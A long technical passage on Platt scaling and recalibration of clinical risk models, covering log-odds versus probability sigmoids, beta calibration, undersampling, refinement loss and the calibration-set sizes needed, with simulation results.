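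Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, credit Böken's *On the appropriateness of Platt scaling in classifier calibration* (2021) with showing that Platt scaling is justified in more situations than its critics had suggested. Berta and colleagues also cite Böken when they reject the idea that fitting a sigmoid assumes normally distributed scores. Kull and colleagues, who criticize the method, accept that the sigmoid can be exactly right for some non-normal score distributions.

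Suppose a score counts warning signs and follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 6 among patients who have the event and 2 among those who do not. A count of s is then 3ˢ × exp(-4) times as probable in the first group as in the second. With an event rate of 10%, the log-odds of the event are 1.10s - 6.20, which is linear in s. A count of 3 gives a risk of 5%, and a count of 6 gives a risk of 60%. The sigmoid is exactly right here, even though the scores are skewed whole numbers and their variance is three times as large among events as among non-events.

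Testing whether the scores are normal is therefore the wrong way to decide whether to use Platt scaling. For calibration sets of at least 500 cases, *Calibration Meets Reality* (Sinaga and Nair, 2025) recommends applying the Shapiro-Wilk test of normality to all the scores together and switching to isotonic regression if the test rejects normality. But scores pooled from two normal distributions with different means are not normal. In the example with means of 1 and -1 and a 10% event rate, the pooled scores are skewed to the right, and a test on 500 patients would usually detect this. The procedure would then reject the sigmoid even though it is exactly right.

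A more direct check is to group the calibration patients by score and plot the log-odds of the observed frequency in each group. A roughly straight line supports the sigmoid. Another check is to add a squared term to the fit and see whether predictions for new patients improve.

### Sigmoids fitted on probabilities

Kull and colleagues showed that a sigmoid fitted on raw probabilities can make a calibrated model worse, because no such sigmoid leaves every prediction unchanged. The log-odds of an unchanged prediction grow without limit as the prediction approaches 1, while the sigmoid's log-odds, a × p + b, can never exceed a + b.

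Fitting a sigmoid to scores that are already perfectly calibrated introduces an error that does not vanish as the calibration set grows. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) makes this point for propensity scores, which are estimates of the probability that a person receives a treatment, but still describes the method as useful for small samples.

A sigmoid fitted on probabilities is steepest in the middle and flatter towards both ends, so it spreads out predictions that are crowded around the middle. This helps an underconfident model but not an overconfident one, which needs a curve that is steep at the ends and flatter in the middle. *Beyond sigmoids* shows this with AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, on a set of satellite images. The AdaBoost probabilities were too extreme, and the sigmoid fitted them very poorly. On a set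 of vowel recordings, a naive Bayes classifier, which treats every feature as independent evidence, was already quite well calibrated. In both cases the sigmoid gave a worse log loss and Brier score than the original probabilities.

These criticisms apply to one of two methods called "Platt scaling". In *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, Tasche (2025) notes that authors use the name both for a sigmoid of the probability and for a sigmoid of its log-odds. Anyone reading a verdict on Platt scaling needs to check which one was fitted.

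### The log-odds version and beta calibration

The sigmoid fitted on log-odds does include the identity. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, arrived at this version by a different route. Normal distributions extend to infinity in both directions, so they are an unnatural choice for scores between 0 and 1. The authors used beta distributions instead, a flexible family of distributions on exactly that range. Repeating the Bayes calculation with one beta distribution for each class gives a map with three parameters:

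log-odds of the event = a₁ × log(p) - a₂ × log(1 - p) + b

When a₁ and a₂ are equal, the right-hand side becomes a₁ × logit(p) + b, which is the sigmoid on log-odds. The two-parameter version is a special case of beta calibration, and the identity is the case where a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 0. As with normal scores, only the ratio between the two densities has to have the form that beta distributions would give, so the predictions themselves don't have to follow beta distributions.

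The third parameter allows different corrections for low and high risks. When p is small, log(1 - p) is close to 0, so a₁ controls the low end of the scale. When p is near 1, log p is close to 0, so a₂ controls the high end. The table compares two maps that correct high predictions almost equally.

| Original prediction | Log-odds sigmoid (a = 0.5, b = 0) | Beta calibration (a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.5, b = 0) |
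|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 25% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 75% | 74% |
| 99% | 91% | 91% |

If a model is overconfident only when it predicts a high risk, a sigmoid on log-odds cannot fully correct the high predictions without distorting the low ones, because it applies the same slope to all of them. Shrinking the high predictions by the full amount would raise a correct prediction of 1% to 9%. Beta calibration can shrink the high predictions and leave the low ones almost unchanged.

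Ordinary logistic regression software can fit the three parameters by regressing the outcome on log(p) and -log(1 - p). If either coefficient is negative, the calibrated probability decreases as p increases over part of its range. Kull and colleagues suggest dropping that predictor and refitting, although they never had to do this in their experiments. Estimating the extra parameter well requires more data.

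Two parameters are enough to correct some kinds of overconfidence. Suppose a naive Bayes classifier receives three test results that all measure the same thing, so it counts the same evidence three times. If half of all patients have the event, the classifier multiplies the correct log-odds by three, and a patient whose true risk is 70% gets a prediction of 93%. A slope of 1/3 corrects this prediction and every other patient's. If the event rate is not 50%, the correction also needs an intercept, but it is still a straight line on the log-odds scale.

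### Training on only some of the non-events

When an outcome is rare, developers have few events and very many non-events. Training on all of them can be slow, and some classifiers tend to neglect the rare class. Developers therefore often undersample, training on all the events but only a random share of the non-events. This raises the event rate in the training data, so the model's predictions are too high for real patients.

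Suppose 1,000 patients each have a true risk of 5%, so 50 have the event and 950 do not. If the developer keeps all the events but only 10% of the non-events, 50 events and 95 non-events remain, an event rate of 50/145, or 34%. A model that learns perfectly from the reduced data will therefore predict 34% for a patient whose risk is 5%.

The same calculation works for every group of patients. Keeping a share r of the non-events multiplies the odds of the event by 1/r. On the log-odds scale this is a constant shift:

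logit(true risk) = logit(prediction) + log(r)

With r = 0.1, the log-odds shift by -2.3 for every patient. This turns a prediction of 9% into a true risk of 1%, and a prediction of 71% into 20%. The correction is a sigmoid on log-odds with a slope of 1 and an intercept of log(r). If the developer knows r and trusts the model in all other respects, the formula corrects the predictions without a calibration set.

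The correction for a hospital with a different event rate has the same form. It assumes that the predictors have the same distribution at both hospitals among patients with the event, and likewise among patients without it. Random undersampling satisfies this assumption by design, but a move to another hospital may not. Tasche considers the harder case in which the new event rate is known but nobody has recorded individual outcomes. Many adjustments to the risks would then make the average prediction match the event rate. One is to multiply every risk by the same factor, but this can produce probabilities above 1. A constant shift in log-odds avoids this, but it is correct only if the distribution of predictors within each group is unchanged.

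If a developer fits a sigmoid to correct for undersampling, the calibration set has to contain all of its non-events, because a set undersampled in the same way would hide the error. Phelps and colleagues proved that a sigmoid fitted on raw probabilities cannot correct a model that has learned the undersampled data perfectly. The log-odds of the true risk are a linear function of the log-odds of the prediction, but this sigmoid makes them a linear function of the prediction itself. Fitting the sigmoid on the log-odds of the prediction solves the problem. They also proved that the sigmoid on raw probabilities can be exactly right if the model's predictions are pushed towards 50% along a sigmoid curve.

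For other flaws they recommend a logistic generalised additive model, which replaces the straight line on the log-odds scale with a smooth curve fitted to the data. To compare the options, they simulated patients with known risks and predictions from four hypothetical models. One model was perfect on the undersampled data, one pushed predictions towards 50%, one pushed them towards 0 and 100%, and one was nearly right on average but had random errors. The table shows the typical distance (root mean squared error) between the corrected prediction and the true risk, in percentage points, with an event rate of 11% and a million patients in the calibration set.

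| Correction | Perfect model | Pushed towards 50% | Pushed towards 0 and 100% | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shift, log(r) | 0 | 5.07 | 12.11 | 2.14 |
| Sigmoid on probabilities | 0.87 | 0.04 | 2.48 | 2.23 |
| Sigmoid on log-odds | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 2.05 |
| Additive model on log-odds | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 2.05 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 2.08 |

The known shift corrected the perfect model exactly but was by far the worst choice for the two distorted ones, because it corrects only the undersampling. The sigmoid on log-odds did well for the perfect model and tolerably for the others. It could not fully repair the model with extreme predictions, because the distortion that Phelps and colleagues built into that model is not a straight line on the log-odds scale. Platt scaling therefore only partly corrects some forms of overconfidence.

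The additive model did well in all four cases, but the calibration set contained about 110,000 events. With 100,000 calibration patients and an event rate of 0.22%, or about 220 events, the additive model's error for the perfect model was 2.5 times that of the sigmoid on log-odds. With one million patients, the two did equally well.

In the simulation, after calibration with a sigmoid on raw probabilities, the model that pushed predictions towards 50% was more accurate than the perfect model. A developer who calibrated all the candidates this way and kept the most accurate would have chosen the distorted model.

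### Why no map improves refinement

In the last column of the table, every correction leaves an error of at least 2 percentage points. Random errors had given patients with different risks the same prediction, and no later step that uses only the prediction can assign those patients different risks.

This is a general limit on recalibration. For the Brier score, the two parts of the loss are

- calibration loss: the average of (prediction - c)²
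- refinement loss: the average of c × (1 - c)

where c is the observed frequency among patients who receive the same prediction. A recalibration map changes the predictions, but patients who had the same prediction before still have the same one afterwards. The map can keep two groups apart or merge them, but it cannot split a group. If it keeps all groups apart, every c stays the same and so does the refinement loss. If it merges groups with different frequencies, the refinement loss goes up.

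For model B from the earlier example, a map that gave everyone a 25% risk would be perfectly calibrated but would raise the refinement loss from 0.165 to 0.1875. The increase of 0.0225 is the variance of the true risks that the map no longer distinguishes.

Platt scaling with any nonzero slope, even a negative one, maps different scores to different probabilities, so it leaves the refinement loss unchanged. Isotonic regression often merges neighbouring scores, which can raise the refinement loss slightly.

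*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to compare calibration methods. Since no map can reduce the refinement loss, any fall in the Brier score or log loss after recalibration must come from better calibration. A developer can measure this fall on test data without choosing bins, which the ECE requires. If the score rises, the map has made the predictions worse overall.

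The Brier score can change little even when individual risk estimates improve noticeably. For the perfect model in the simulation by Phelps and colleagues, the Brier score was 0.09280 with the sigmoid on probabilities and 0.09272 with the sigmoid on log-odds, but the typical error in a patient's risk was 20 times larger with the sigmoid on probabilities. Most of a Brier score is refinement loss, which is the same for both.

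### Opposite errors in two subgroups

Platt scaling uses one map for all patients, so it gives the same corrected risk to everyone with the same score. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for 1,000 patients in each of two wards, and 120 patients in the first ward and 280 in the second have the event. The overall frequency is 400 in 2,000, or 20%, so there is no overall error for the fit to correct. The predictions remain 8 percentage points too high in the first ward and 8 points too low in the second.

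A single map can also make predictions worse for a subgroup on which the model was accurate. Suppose the model predicts 30% for everyone, and the true risk is 30% in one ward and 10% in another of the same size. The fitted map lowers every prediction to 20%. The Brier score improves because the largest error has halved, but predictions for the first ward are now 10 points too low.

Tasche describes in general terms the assumption behind a single map, which is that the true risk is a function of the old score. This is a strong condition. It holds only if the score contains all the information about the outcome that the patient's features contain. It fails if ward, age or sex still changes the risk among patients with the same score.

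One remedy is to fit a separate sigmoid for each subgroup. In the first example, the intercept would be -0.61 for one ward and +0.44 for the other, with the slope kept at 1. The limit on refinement no longer applies, because the correction uses the ward as well as the score. The refinement loss falls from 0.160 to 0.154, and the AUC rises above 0.5. However, each fit then includes only its own subgroup's events, and the developer has to know in advance which subgroups matter. Multicalibration, a related idea from fairness research, requires predictions to be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once.

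### What a larger calibration set can achieve

Sinaga and Nair state a theorem that the fitted parameters of Platt scaling converge to "the true parameters" as the calibration set grows, provided only that the true risk rises strictly with the score. If that were correct, Platt scaling would calibrate any classifier that ranks cases correctly by risk, given enough data.

However, the proof also assumes that the true risk is exactly a sigmoid of the score for some choice of parameters, an assumption missing from the theorem. Otherwise there would be no true parameters to converge to. Given this, the result is the standard one for logistic regression, and the errors in the parameters shrink in proportion to 1/√n for a calibration set of n patients.

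Suppose a score takes the values -1, 0 and 1 equally often, with true risks of 5%, 10% and 60%. The risk rises strictly with the score, as the theorem requires, but the log-odds of -2.94, -2.20 and 0.41 are not linear in the score, so no sigmoid fits all three risks exactly. The sigmoid with the lowest expected log loss has a slope of 2.01 and an intercept of -1.71.

| Score | True risk | Best sigmoid |
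|---|---|---|
| -1 | 5% | 2.4% |
| 0 | 10% | 15.3% |
| 1 | 60% | 57.4% |

As the calibration set grows, Platt scaling converges to the values in the last column, which put the lowest-risk patients at half their true risk and the middle group at one and a half times theirs. The average error is 3.5 percentage points, and more data would not remove it. The corrected predictions still have a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so checking those two numbers would not reveal the error.

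*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with an example in which the classifier's output takes four values and Platt scaling leaves the predictions miscalibrated even with infinite data. Sinaga and Nair also state that the calibration error grows gracefully as the true curve departs from a sigmoid, which is compatible with both examples but doesn't limit how large the error can be.

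Isotonic regression has a stronger guarantee because it requires no particular shape. Rossellini and colleagues measure calibration by the cutoff calibration error. For each range of predictions, they add up the differences between outcomes and predictions within the range and divide by the total number of patients. The error is the largest such value over all ranges. They prove that for isotonic regression on n patients, it is at most about 35/√n with 95% probability, whatever the distribution of the data.

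This bound is of little use at the usual size of a clinical calibration set. With 1,000 patients it is 1.1, more than the largest possible error, and it falls to 0.05 only at about 500,000 patients. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that isotonic regression is better than a sigmoid on a few hundred patients. For large samples, Rossellini and colleagues also propose a modified Platt scaling with the same kind of guarantee.

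*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves that Platt scaling can succeed for linear classifiers with very many features, where overfitting is severe. Under certain conditions, the sigmoid fitted on held-out data converges to a perfectly calibrated predictor as the held-out set grows. The limit is then also optimal for a family of losses that includes the Brier score and log loss. The sigmoid is fitted to the classifier's linear score, not to a probability.

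Without assumptions about the data, nobody can guarantee a small ECE for a Platt-scaled model. Rossellini and colleagues prove that any method with such a guarantee for every possible distribution must give most patients one of a limited number of distinct predictions. A sigmoid gives a different prediction for every score, so it can't have this guarantee when the scores are continuous. Hardly any two patients then share a prediction, and the frequency of the outcome at a single predicted risk can't be estimated unless the true curve is smooth. The cutoff calibration error compares predictions and outcomes over ranges, so it can be estimated for any model, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

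## Simulations with known risks: how large the held-out set must be

The mathematical guarantees are too loose to help a hospital that has a few hundred patients for calibration. Simulations give more useful numbers, because they are the only studies in which researchers can compare a prediction with a patient's true risk. Real records contain only outcomes, so a hospital would need about 3,500 patients who all received a prediction of 10% to confirm that the prediction is right to within one percentage point.

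In a simulation, the researcher writes the formula for the risk. A computer generates patients with random characteristics, calculates each patient's true risk from the formula and draws an outcome with that probability. The researcher then trains a model on some of these patients, fits a sigmoid on others (the calibration set), and compares the corrected predictions for a new group with their true risks. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how much the result depends on which patients are in the calibration set. However, the results apply only to populations similar to the simulated one.

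### How much chance moves the fitted sigmoid

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 10% risk for every patient, and a developer fits the calibration intercept on 100 held-out patients. The expected number of events is 10, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual, and calibration would then change the correct 10% to 7% or 13%.

The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, expresses this on the log-odds scale. When all patients have the same predicted risk, the standard error of the intercept is

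√(1/events + 1/non-events)

With 10 events and 90 non-events, the standard error of the event rate's log-odds is 0.33. With 500 patients, 50 of whom have the event, it is 0.15, and a chance error of one standard error changes a 10% risk estimate to 8.7% or 11.4%.

The formula also shows why the number of events matters more than the number of patients. Ten events among 1,000 patients give a standard error of 0.32, only slightly smaller than ten events among 100 patients give. At an event rate of 1%, a calibration set of 500 patients contains about 5 events and the standard error is 0.45, which is larger than for 100 patients at an event rate of 10%.

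Platt scaling also estimates a slope, and this adds uncertainty. Riley, Collins and colleagues give the general formula for logistic regression in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025). For a sigmoid on log-odds, the variance (the squared standard error) of a corrected prediction with original log-odds x is

(1/n) × (1, x) I⁻¹ (1, x)ᵀ

where n is the number of calibration patients. I is the average over patients of p(1 - p) times the 2 × 2 matrix with entries 1, x, x and x². This is the Hessian from the fitting algorithm divided by n, so a loss that curves steeply around its minimum means precise parameters.

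The table applies the formula to a hypothetical model that is already calibrated. The model predicts a 5% risk for four fifths of its patients and 30% for the rest, so the event rate is 10% and the AUC is 0.72. The ranges extend one standard error on either side of the correct value.

| Calibration patients | Events | Standard error of slope | What a correct 5% becomes | What a correct 30% becomes |
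|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.34 | 3.1% to 8.1% | 21% to 41% |
| 500 | 50 | 0.15 | 4.0% to 6.2% | 26% to 35% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 | 4.3% to 5.8% | 27% to 33% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.08 | 4.5% to 5.6% | 28% to 32% |

The error would be larger than these ranges in about a third of calibration sets. Halving the error requires four times as many patients. The slope is also harder to estimate when a model's predictions are close together, because a narrow range of predictions provides less information about the slope. If the spread of the log-odds is half as wide, the same precision requires about four times as many patients.

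Refitting the intercept replaces the model's original error with a random error whose typical size is the standard error of the new estimate. Refitting therefore helps, on average, only if the original error is larger than that standard error, which at an event rate of 10% is 0.33 with 100 patients and 0.15 with 500. The same reasoning applies to the slope.

### A simulation of four levels of recalibration

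Ebrahim Khaled Ebrahim, a statistician at Alexandria University, tested this in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*. Ebrahim registered the design and the rules for interpreting the results on October 8, 2026, before the main run, which makes it harder to choose favourable comparisons afterwards.

The study simulated 58 scenarios. Forty-eight combined four sizes of development set (200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients), three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%) and four shapes for the relationship between patients' characteristics and risk. The shapes were a straight line on the log-odds scale, a smooth curve, a relationship with interactions between characteristics, and one with an asymmetric link in place of the sigmoid. The other ten scenarios added complications such as 22 columns of pure noise.

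Three of the models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, were tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on simulated tables. They take the development patients as a prompt and return a risk for each new patient, without fitting any parameters to the data. The reference was FLIC, a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps it stable when events are few. Ebrahim also ran ordinary logistic regression, ridge regression, a generalised additive model, and LightGBM (an ensemble of decision trees) with Platt scaling.

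For FLIC and the three foundation models, Ebrahim compared four levels of recalibration:

- none
- refitting the intercept only
- logistic recalibration
- isotonic regression

Each was fitted on 100 or 500 extra patients from the target population (Ebrahim's "local rows"). The measure was the "true ICI", which is the ICI calculated with a curve smoothed through the true risks instead of the outcomes. A true ICI of 0.01 means predictions are off by one percentage point on average. Because smoothing is imperfect, even using the true risks as predictions gave a true ICI between 0.0008 and 0.0041.

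When the models had learned from 500 patients, every level of recalibration on 100 local rows made them worse. In one scenario with an event rate of 10%, logistic recalibration raised the true ICI of TabPFN-3.5 from 0.0153 to 0.0346. Chance alone explains such an increase, because an intercept with a standard error of 0.33 moves a risk of 10% by about 2.4 percentage points on average, even without any error in the slope.

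At an event rate of 3%, about 5% of 100-row samples contain no events. The recalibration can't be fitted to those samples, so Ebrahim's averages leave them out. The results for 100 rows would look even worse if those samples could be included.

For models trained on 500 patients, refitting the intercept or the sigmoid on 500 held-out rows kept the error about the same or lowered it slightly. Recalibration helped much more when the original model was poor. When FLIC was trained on only 200 patients at an event rate of 3%, or about six events, its median calibration slope was 0.53. Recalibrating it on 500 rows, which contained about 15 events, reduced its true ICI from 0.0190 to 0.0084.

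Isotonic regression was the worst of the four levels with both 100 and 500 rows. Its flexibility makes it less accurate when events are scarce, particularly at the ends of the scale. It assigns a risk of 0 to every patient who scores below everyone in the calibration set who had the event. Suppose the 40 lowest-scoring patients in a set of 100 each have a true risk of 3%. There is a 30% chance that none of them has the event, and isotonic regression would then predict zero risk for patients like them. A sigmoid uses all the patients to estimate its two parameters, so it depends less on a few outcomes at the bottom of the scale.

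Recalibration also increased calibration error after training on 3,000 patients from the same population. Ebrahim found that fitting a sigmoid to 500 local patients made three of the four models worse. For Mitra-v2, TabPFN-3.5 and FLIC, the true ICI went up by between 0.004 and 0.011. At an event rate of 10%, FLIC's true ICI before recalibration was only 0.006 to 0.009, so an increase of that size can double the error. TabICLv2's true ICI rose by at most 0.005, probably because the sigmoid had more miscalibration to correct. Its developers ship it with a setting that makes its predictions more extreme, and its median calibration slope settled near 0.9 however many patients it was trained on.

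After logistic recalibration on 500 rows, the foundation models were about as well calibrated as FLIC in every scenario where they could be compared, so the choice between them mattered little for calibration.

These recalibration results come from a fixed set of scenarios, nearly all with eight predictors and an AUC of about 0.80. Ebrahim also generated 1,000 random designs to test the comparisons between models more widely, and most of those comparisons did not hold. The random designs had no recalibration samples, so nobody has checked the recalibration results in the same way. The general pattern still agrees with the standard errors, which don't depend on the choice of scenarios.

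### Real data with a change in event rate

Ebrahim then applied the same models to four sets of real patient data. In two comparisons the event rate differed greatly between the training and test patients, and recalibration on 500 local rows removed most of the error.

The International Stroke Trial recorded whether patients were dead or dependent on others six months after a stroke. This was the outcome for 80% of patients in the United Kingdom, where the models were trained, and 55% in the other countries. In the sepsis data, the outcome was death in hospital. The death rate was 4.9% in the training admissions, which did not meet the current definition of sepsis, and 19% in the test admissions, which did.

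| Data | Event rate in training | Event rate in testing | ICI before | ICI after a sigmoid on 500 local rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke: death or dependency | 80% | 55% | 0.20–0.22 | 0.014–0.023 |
| Sepsis: death in hospital | 4.9% | 19% | 0.12–0.14 | 0.025–0.033 |

Before recalibration, the predicted risks were wrong by 20 percentage points or more in the stroke data. Training on more patients didn't help, because the extra patients came from the population with the wrong event rate. Recalibrating on 100 rows helped less than recalibrating on 500.

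The true risks are unknown here, so the table gives the ordinary ICI. Ebrahim labels the real-data results exploratory because the analysis departed from the registered plan in several places. The gains are far too large for these departures to change the conclusion, but tests of fit still detected miscalibration in the corrected risks in many of the samples.

Refitting the intercept helps when it removes a larger error than it adds, which explains both the harm in the simulation and the gain in the real data. A logistic regression trained on 3,000 patients at an event rate of 10% has a chance error of about 0.06 in its overall log-odds. Refitting the intercept on 500 patients replaces this with an error of about 0.15, so the model gets worse. In the stroke data, the intercept was wrong by 1.1 to 1.5, and 500 patients at an event rate of 55% can estimate it with a standard error of 0.09.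 The correction removes an error more than ten times as large as the one it adds.

| Situation | Typical error in the intercept before | Typical error after refitting on 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 3,000 patients from the same population, event rate 10% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Stroke model used in other countries | 1.1–1.5 | 0.09 |
| Sepsis model used on patients with a higher death rate | 1.2–1.5 | 0.11 |

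Ebrahim also tested models on an intermediate case, CRASH-2, a trial of treatment for bleeding after injury, and held out whole hospitals for the test. After training on 3,000 patients, every model was still overconfident, with median slopes of 0.70 to 0.85, which is 0.15 to 0.30 below the ideal of 1. The slope in the earlier example had a standard error of 0.15 with 500 patients, so the benefit of recalibration would be modest or nil. A large training set is therefore a reason to skip recalibration only if new patients come from the same population.

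### Detecting a fault takes more patients than reducing it

Some researchers recommend testing whether a model needs recalibration before changing it, since an unnecessary correction only adds noise. The test compares the fitted sigmoid with one that has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Tan and Heagerty (2020), in *Predictive case control designs for modification learning*, calculated how many patients this test needs. In their simulation, the true intercept was -0.41, which divides the odds by 1.5, the true slope was 0.8, and the event rate in the original population was 10%. Detecting this miscalibration 80% of the time took close to 1,000 patients, or about 100 events.

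This fault is moderate but barely changes most patients' predictions. A prediction of 10% becomes 10.3% because the effects of the intercept and slope nearly cancel. A prediction of 80% becomes 67%, but few patients have predictions that high, so most of the evidence about the fault comes from a small part of the sample.

Tan and Heagerty therefore suggest choosing patients by their predicted risk when outcomes are expensive to collect, for example because a clinician has to read each record. They took half of the sample from patients with a predicted risk above 27% and half from the rest. The test then reached the same power with about 200 patients instead of 1,000. Oversampling high-risk patients doesn't bias the sigmoid as long as selection depends only on the score, because the sampled patients with a given score are still typical of all patients with that score. Selecting patients by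 their outcome, as in undersampling, would shift the intercept.

Detecting a calibration fault requires more held-out patients than improving the predictions does. With 500 patients and an event rate of 10%, the intercept has a standard error of 0.15, so correcting an overall shift of 0.41 reduces the error in most samples. A hospital that recalibrates only after a test finds a significant fault will fail to correct some models that a sigmoid would have improved. Testing first mainly protects against applying a sigmoid that makes predictions worse, which is most likely when the model was trained on many patients from the same population.

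### Rules for the size of the calibration set

Older advice usually gave one number for all situations. Tan and Heagerty cite an earlier calculation that 312 events are needed to correct predictions that are 25% too extreme on the odds scale. A common rule of thumb reserved isotonic regression for calibration sets of at least about 1,000 cases and recommended Platt scaling for smaller ones. Isotonic regression does need more data, but the number of events matters more than the number of cases. A set of 1,000 patients contains 100 events at an event rate of 10% and only 10 at an event rate of 1%.

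Outside medicine, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) found that more flexible corrections needed more data. It counted the labelled items per group of similar questions that each method needed to bring the average ECE below 65% of its original value. Temperature scaling, which fits only a slope, needed 10 items. Platt scaling needed 20, a method that replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin needed 40, and isotonic regression needed 80. Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling from 40 items onwards. With 320 items it had reduced the ECE to 0.046, while temperature scaling had stopped improving at 0.078. These small numbers don't carry over to rare clinical outcomes, but the order of the methods agrees with Ebrahim's results.

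More recent methods base the sample size on how precise the risk estimates must be. Riley, Collins and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no findings. A standard calculation, which aims at good performance on average, gives a minimum of 453 people for updating the model, 27 of whom would have an ulcer. With that sample, a patient with a true risk of 49% would have a 95% interval from 28% to 70%. Giving every patient an interval no more than 10 percentage points wide would require 9,126 people.

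Treatment decisions may not require such precision. If doctors give preventive treatment above a risk of 6%, a patient with a true risk of 49% gets it whether the estimate is 28% or 70%, and 453 people seem to be enough. If the threshold is 20%, the group with a true risk of 13% is more likely to get an estimate above it, and a sample of about 1,224 would be more suitable.

The same calculation works for a sigmoid. In the earlier example of a model that predicts 5% or 30%, a developer who wants the 95% interval for the 30% group to run from about 25% to 35% needs about 1,600 calibration patients, including about 160 with the event.

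A sample size that gives good results on average can still often give a poor one. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, propose choosing the sample size so that a model has a high probability of acceptable performance, such as an 80% chance that its calibration slope is between 0.85 and 1.15. They developed the idea for training models, but it also suits the sigmoid. With 500 calibration patients and a 10% event rate, the average fitted intercept is close to the true value, but individual fits are within 0.1 of it only about half the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 1,800 patients, or 180 events.

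Many hospitals cannot reach these numbers. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a score for the risk of unplanned readmission within 30 days at a main hospital and two smaller ones in Tennessee. According to a published guideline, the smaller hospitals needed 16,461 and 15,299 patients for local recalibration, but they had 3,187 and 905. Sigmoids fitted on the smaller hospitals' own patients brought calibration closer to the ideal than the main hospital's sigmoid did, but the results varied more. A sigmoid fitted on patients from all three hospitals was almost the same as the main hospital's, because the main hospital supplied at least 88% of the data.

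The guideline and the rule about standard errors serve different purposes. A hospital with 905 patients can't estimate its sigmoid precisely, but a local correction may still be better than none if the original model is poorly calibrated there.

Copying patients to reach the required number doesn't solve the problem. Brown and colleagues tried this, and calibration improved at the larger of the two small hospitals but not at the other. Repeating every patient five times leaves the slope and intercept of an ordinary logistic regression unchanged, but makes the reported standard error less than half its real size. The improvement at one hospital therefore can't come from extra information.

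### Fitting only the intercept

A small hospital can reduce the noise by fitting fewer parameters. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated developing a model with data from some patients in the target population and others in a related one, such as another country or an earlier period. They varied the event rate, the mix of patients and the effects of the predictors across 2,592 scenarios, each repeated 200 times.

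Training on the related data and then recalibrating on the target patients often worked better than training on the target patients alone. Fitting both the slope and the intercept gave more variable calibration than fitting only the intercept, but fitting only the intercept worked poorly when the predictors had different effects in the two populations, because shifting every patient's score by the same amount can't correct the slope. Fitting only the intercept is the better choice when events are few and the populations differ mainly in event rate. If the model is also overconfident, the hospital needs enough patients to estimate the slope.

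Hospitals also have to decide which patients count as local. *Against reflexive recalibration* argues that there is no consensus on this, and gives the example that patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. Data from a smaller area may match a hospital's patients better but contain fewer events, so two similar hospitals may do better to share one sigmoid.

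### The cost of taking patients away from training

The 500 local patients in Ebrahim's study were extra, so using them for calibration did not shrink the training set. A developer with a single data set usually has to take the calibration patients out of it, which makes the classifier worse.

A simulation by Riley, Whittle and colleagues in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (2026) shows how smaller training sets worsen predictions. They used a model for complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder with high blood pressure. The complication rate was 68%, and the formula for the true risk had an AUC of 0.76. For each method, they trained 1,000 models on samples of 75 women and 1,000 on samples of 456, and tested them all on 100,000 simulated women. The table gives the average results, including the typical error in a woman's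 predicted risk, in percentage points.

| Method | AUC, 75 women | AUC, 456 women | Slope, 75 women | Slope, 456 women | Error, 75 women | Error, 456 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 15 | 5.1 |
| Logistic regression with uniform shrinkage | 0.67 | 0.74 | 1.17 | 0.98 | 13 | 5.0 |
| Random forest with deep trees | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 14 | 11 |
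| Gradient boosting with deep trees | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 24 | 22 |

Logistic regression gained most from the larger sample. Its slope was 0.89 with 456 women, which leaves little for a sigmoid to correct, so setting patients aside for calibration would do more harm than good. The forest and the boosted trees were still severely overconfident with 456 women, so correcting them with a held-out sigmoid justifies losing some training data. Holding out 100 or 150 women would also reduce accuracy much less than the drop from 456 women to 75.

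Uniform shrinkage corrects the slope without any held-out patients. It multiplies all the coefficients of a logistic regression by one factor, which the developer estimates from the training data, and then adjusts the intercept. With 456 women, it moved the average slope from 0.89 to 0.98, but the typical error in a woman's risk fell only from 5.1 to 5.0 points. Most of that error came from uncertainty about the individual coefficients, which a single factor can't remove. With 75 women, the average slope was 1.17, but the slopes of 95% of the models ranged from -5 to 7.6 because the shrinkage factor was estimated from very few patients.

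Before collecting any data, developers can use the procedure that Riley, Whittle and colleagues describe to simulate a calibration set of any size and compare a held-out sigmoid with cross-fitting or no recalibration. For a single population and a stable method such as penalised logistic regression, Ebrahim's results favour training on all patients. Holding out 500 of 3,500 patients for a sigmoid would shrink the training set and then, on average, worsen the model's calibration.

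## Benchmarks across many datasets: neural networks and tree ensembles

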